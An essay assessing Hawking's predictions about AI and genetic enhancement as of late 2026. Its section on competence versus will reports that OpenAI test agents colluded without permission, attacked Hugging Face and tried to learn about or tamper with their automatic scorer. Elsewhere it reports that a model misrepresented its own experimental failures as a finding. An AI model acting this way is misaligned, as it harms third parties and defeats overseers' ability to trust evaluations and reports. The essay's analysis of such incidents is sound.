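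Hawking writes that Bill Gates, Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk "have echoed my concerns", as evidence that attitudes to AI are changing. Dates would have helped here, because two of the three had since softened their views, as Chumley's column showed without mentioning Hawking's sentence. In 2015 Gates said he was concerned about superintelligence, and Wozniak called the future "scary and very bad for people". By 2017 Gates was saying that people should not panic about AI, and in January 2018 Wozniak said that it "doesn't scare me at all".

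Gates's two statements are compatible, since a person can be concerned without panicking. Wozniak had changed his mind, and he later seems to have changed it again. Snopes (2023) lists him among the signers of a March 2023 open letter warning that AI could pose profound risks to humanity.

In December 2018, Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* also used Brooks's review to argue that Hawking and other famous people who worried about AI did not understand it. The site belongs to a centre that promotes human exceptionalism. The article claimed that people by definition cannot design an intelligence greater than their own. That claim needs an argument, since for decades programmers had been building chess programs that could beat them.

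### How the warnings came back

On 1 September 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the publisher, Hachette, reissued the AI chapter in a £5.99 paperback called *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* The paperback also includes Chapter 3, so it contains both of the warnings that made headlines in 2018. Hachette's description highlights the threat of superintelligence and the likelihood of alien life, but doesn't mention superhumans.

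In May 2023, with ChatGPT in the news, the New York Post ran a story about Hawking's warning that AI could mean "the end of the human race". Snopes confirmed that he had said this to the BBC in 2014.

Later writers were less careful about dates. In March 2024 a writer for the entertainment site LADbible connected Hawking's warning with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and suggested that Sora had led to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI research, although OpenAI did not announce Sora until February 2024. That August the site published *Stephen Hawking shared final warning for humanity shortly before he died*. The "final warning" was again from the BBC interview, which Hawking had given more than three years before his death. The site returned to the subject in October 2025 with *Stephen Hawking's warning about AI before he died*, after AI-made videos of him had spread online.

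In July 2026, *This is how humanity will die* (Garkoti, 2026) presented Hawking's predictions about the end of the world as a picture gallery. It called *A Smooth Exit from Eternal Inflation* his final paper, although the paper on soft hair came out later. Hawking makes no prediction about 2026 in the book's AI chapter. The only future year he names there is 2025, by which he expected the world to have about thirty cities of more than ten million people.

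## How do the book's claims look in December 2026?

As of December 2026, Hawking's main claims about AI have held up well. AI has overtaken people at some kinds of intellectual work, about ninety years before his deadline, and it now helps to build its successors. His reasoning looks weaker, because spending on computers mattered more than Moore's Law. Genetically engineered superhumans still look a long way off, although a scientist announced the first gene-edited babies six weeks after the launch.

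### Overtaking people within a century

Hawking wrote that computers were "likely to overtake humans in intelligence at some point in the next hundred years". The strongest evidence for this so far comes from mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the irregular pattern of the prime numbers with a function now called the zeta function. He hypothesised that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. Yates (2026) explained in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that a proof carried a million-dollar prize and that mathematicians had failed to find one for more than 160 years.

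On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found "working with Claude", the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean's users certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. They confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis itself and not an easier one, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

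*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays the journalist Konstantin Kakaes's description of how the proof came from months of repeated work with Claude, guided by an expert. The proof therefore shows that a mathematician with AI can do what no mathematician had managed without it. That is a little less than AI overtaking mathematicians, although Euronews gave AI the credit in its headline, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026).

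OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results in October is better evidence about AI working alone, since most of them came from a single prompt. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that month that AI had also proved this hypothesis, a weaker version of Riemann's statement. Human experts have worked through that proof, but Alpöge's proof will take them much longer because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

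AI models do much worse at ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the test, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment that allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The other, Claude Fable 5.1, designed a cluttered graphic despite having many examples of Epoch's style. Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable could usually do it at the first attempt.

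These results are less contradictory than they look. A model can get automatic feedback on whether a proof works, but a person has to judge whether a graphic communicates well. Hong and colleagues also found that AI did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones.

Hawking wrote as if intelligence were a single scale, with snails far below people and computers passing people at some point. The evidence of 2026 suggests that computers will pass people at different tasks in different years. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined artificial general intelligence as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He judged that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. Hawking's claim is partly borne out, and more than ninety years remain in the period it covers.

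His condition about Moore's Law has done worse. Doubling every eighteen months gives

2^(6/1.5) = 16

times as much computing power after six years. In 2024 Epoch estimated that the computing used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold every year. Even the lower rate gives

4^6 = 4,096

over the same period. Better chips explain only a small part of this growth. Companies also bought far more chips and ran them for longer, and researchers found better algorithms. The book's virtuous cycle of investment fits this history better than Moore's Law does, but Hawking doesn't use it in his forecast.

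### AI improving AI

Hawking's intelligence explosion requires AI that can improve itself "without human help". On 18 November, OpenAI published relevant measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

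The agents' abilities are very uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a model after its training. OpenAI's researchers also changed the mix of tasks they delegated during the year, so some of the improvement in the averages may have come from choosing tasks better. The figures leave out any work the researchers kept for themselves.

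That work probably includes much of the hardest thinking. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment from August 2026 that tested such work directly. Agents received the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars of credit for using AI models. They had to do the research themselves, without the quick and reliable signs of success that most tests provide. The experiment showed that agents can't yet do this kind of research.

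The best outside estimate of how much AI speeds up AI development is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

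METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

At a steady pace of 1.9, ten years would bring nineteen years of progress, but in an explosion the pace itself would keep rising. That could happen, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But people still set the goals, supply many of the ideas and check the results. Hawking was right that AI would help to design AI, but it is not yet clear whether an explosion will follow.

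### Competence, or a will of its own?

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about which of Hawking's two dangers is more realistic: an AI that harms people as a side effect of pursuing its goals, as in his anthill analogy, or an AI with a will of its own.

OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated without permission and helped each other cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

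Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behavior over six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning as they worked. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some wanted solutions to particular tasks, and others wanted shared infrastructure or login details. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

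The anthill analogy fits better, because the agents showed no sign of a grudge against Hugging Face, which had things that might help them pass the test. Their interest in infrastructure also matches Omohundro's point about acquiring resources.

The dam builder in the analogy pursues exactly the project's goal, whereas OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the tasks and many of them pursued a passing score by other means. Some agents also sacrificed their own attempts to gather information for the rest. Trying to pass their own tests doesn't explain this behavior very well. It could be an early sign of a shared purpose that nobody had assigned, or an overly broad interpretation of the original task.

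The investigators studied one week of activity at one company, and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts. The agents were also far from the superintelligence Hawking had in mind. Still, on a small scale, they bore out his warning about competence. It is still unknown whether AI will develop a will of its own.

### Too little safety research

Hawking complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profits did serious research on these risks. That is now out of date. The leading AI companies employ safety researchers, and in November 2023 Britain set up a government institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents.

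Small non-profits still do some of the most important checking. METR carried out the Anthropic assessment, and it investigated the Hugging Face incident with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit. They could do this only on terms the companies accepted. OpenAI redacted little of importance from the Hugging Face report, but the agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, which is one of the first things an outsider would want to know.

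Some people inside the companies also think present precautions are inadequate. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Hawking was right that attitudes were changing. It is harder to tell whether safety research is keeping up with AI, and Pachocki evidently did not think the companies should rely on it to do so.

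### Smaller claims

Hawking wrote that the UN was debating a treaty to ban autonomous weapons. More than a decade of talks had produced no treaty by the end of 2025, although 166 countries had voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject a year earlier. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for a binding agreement by 2026. Hawking also wanted countries to stop the arms race before it began, but they did not. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that can steer themselves towards a target at the end of a flight.

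Hawking reported that the European Parliament had called for regulations on robots that might include "electronic personhood" for the most capable machines. The EU has since passed regulations that do not grant personhood. The Parliament opposed legal personality for AI in 2020, and the AI Act places its duties on the companies that supply and use the systems.

The UN counted 33 cities of more than ten million people in 2025, so Hawking's figure of about thirty was right. It was hardly a forecast, though, because the UN had already counted 33 in figures it published five months before the book came out.

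It is still unclear whether automation will bring "both great prosperity and equality", as he suggested it might. One sign that AI could replace some workers is an OpenAI survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to OpenAI's best agents. But Hong and colleagues noted that AI's economic impact seemed to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. Neither finding is evidence of greater equality, which depends on who receives the money that AI saves.

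He also asked how convincing a digital avatar could be, and imagined digital actors who could "perform otherwise impossible feats". The idea of a digital double appealed to him, mainly as a way to share the workload. In October 2025, people used Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, to make videos of Hawking skateboarding in his wheelchair, being beaten up and facing a crocodile attack, LADbible reported. OpenAI required living public figures to consent before users could depict them, but it allowed videos of historical figures.

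### Superhumans

Hawking expected scientists to start by repairing single genes and to move on to traits such as intelligence this century, whatever the law said.

In late November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. When the panel met at the Science Museum, the pregnancy was well advanced or already over. He had tried to make the girls resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene the virus uses to enter cells. Other scientists pointed out that he had not reproduced the natural mutation that protects some people, and that the effects of his changes were unknown. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

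So Hawking was right that rules would not stop everyone. But He's experiment does not fit neatly into either stage of Hawking's prediction. The embryos had no genetic defect to repair, and resistance to one virus is very different from greater intelligence.

Doctors have made much more progress with genetic repairs that patients don't pass on to their children. In late 2023 regulators in Britain and the United States approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease, which results from a fault in a single gene. Doctors edit the patient's blood stem cells, not the eggs or sperm. This bears out Hawking's hopes for medicine, but it isn't self-designed evolution, because the change isn't inherited.

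The law has mostly moved against inherited genetic changes. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. The US Congress has used spending bills since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Even so, at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans that year to research embryo editing. Both said they wanted to prevent disease.

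Intelligence is much harder to edit, as Hawking recognised. Thousands of genetic differences affect it, most of them very slightly, and each extra edit adds to the risk of damaging the embryo. In 2025 companies such as Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were instead selling predictions of intelligence and disease that parents could use to choose between embryos from fertility treatment.

Choosing an embryo can change much less than designing one, because parents can select only from the combinations of their own genes that happen to occur. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in the journal Cell that picking the embryo with the best genetic score would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Companies now claim larger gains, but even a gain several times that size would not leave everyone else unable to compete. Herasight charged up to $50,000, so the Sunday Times may have been right that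 the rich would get access first.

His predictions about single genes have therefore partly come true. His prediction about superhumans is still undecided, with most of the century left. So far he has also been right that computers would improve faster than people.
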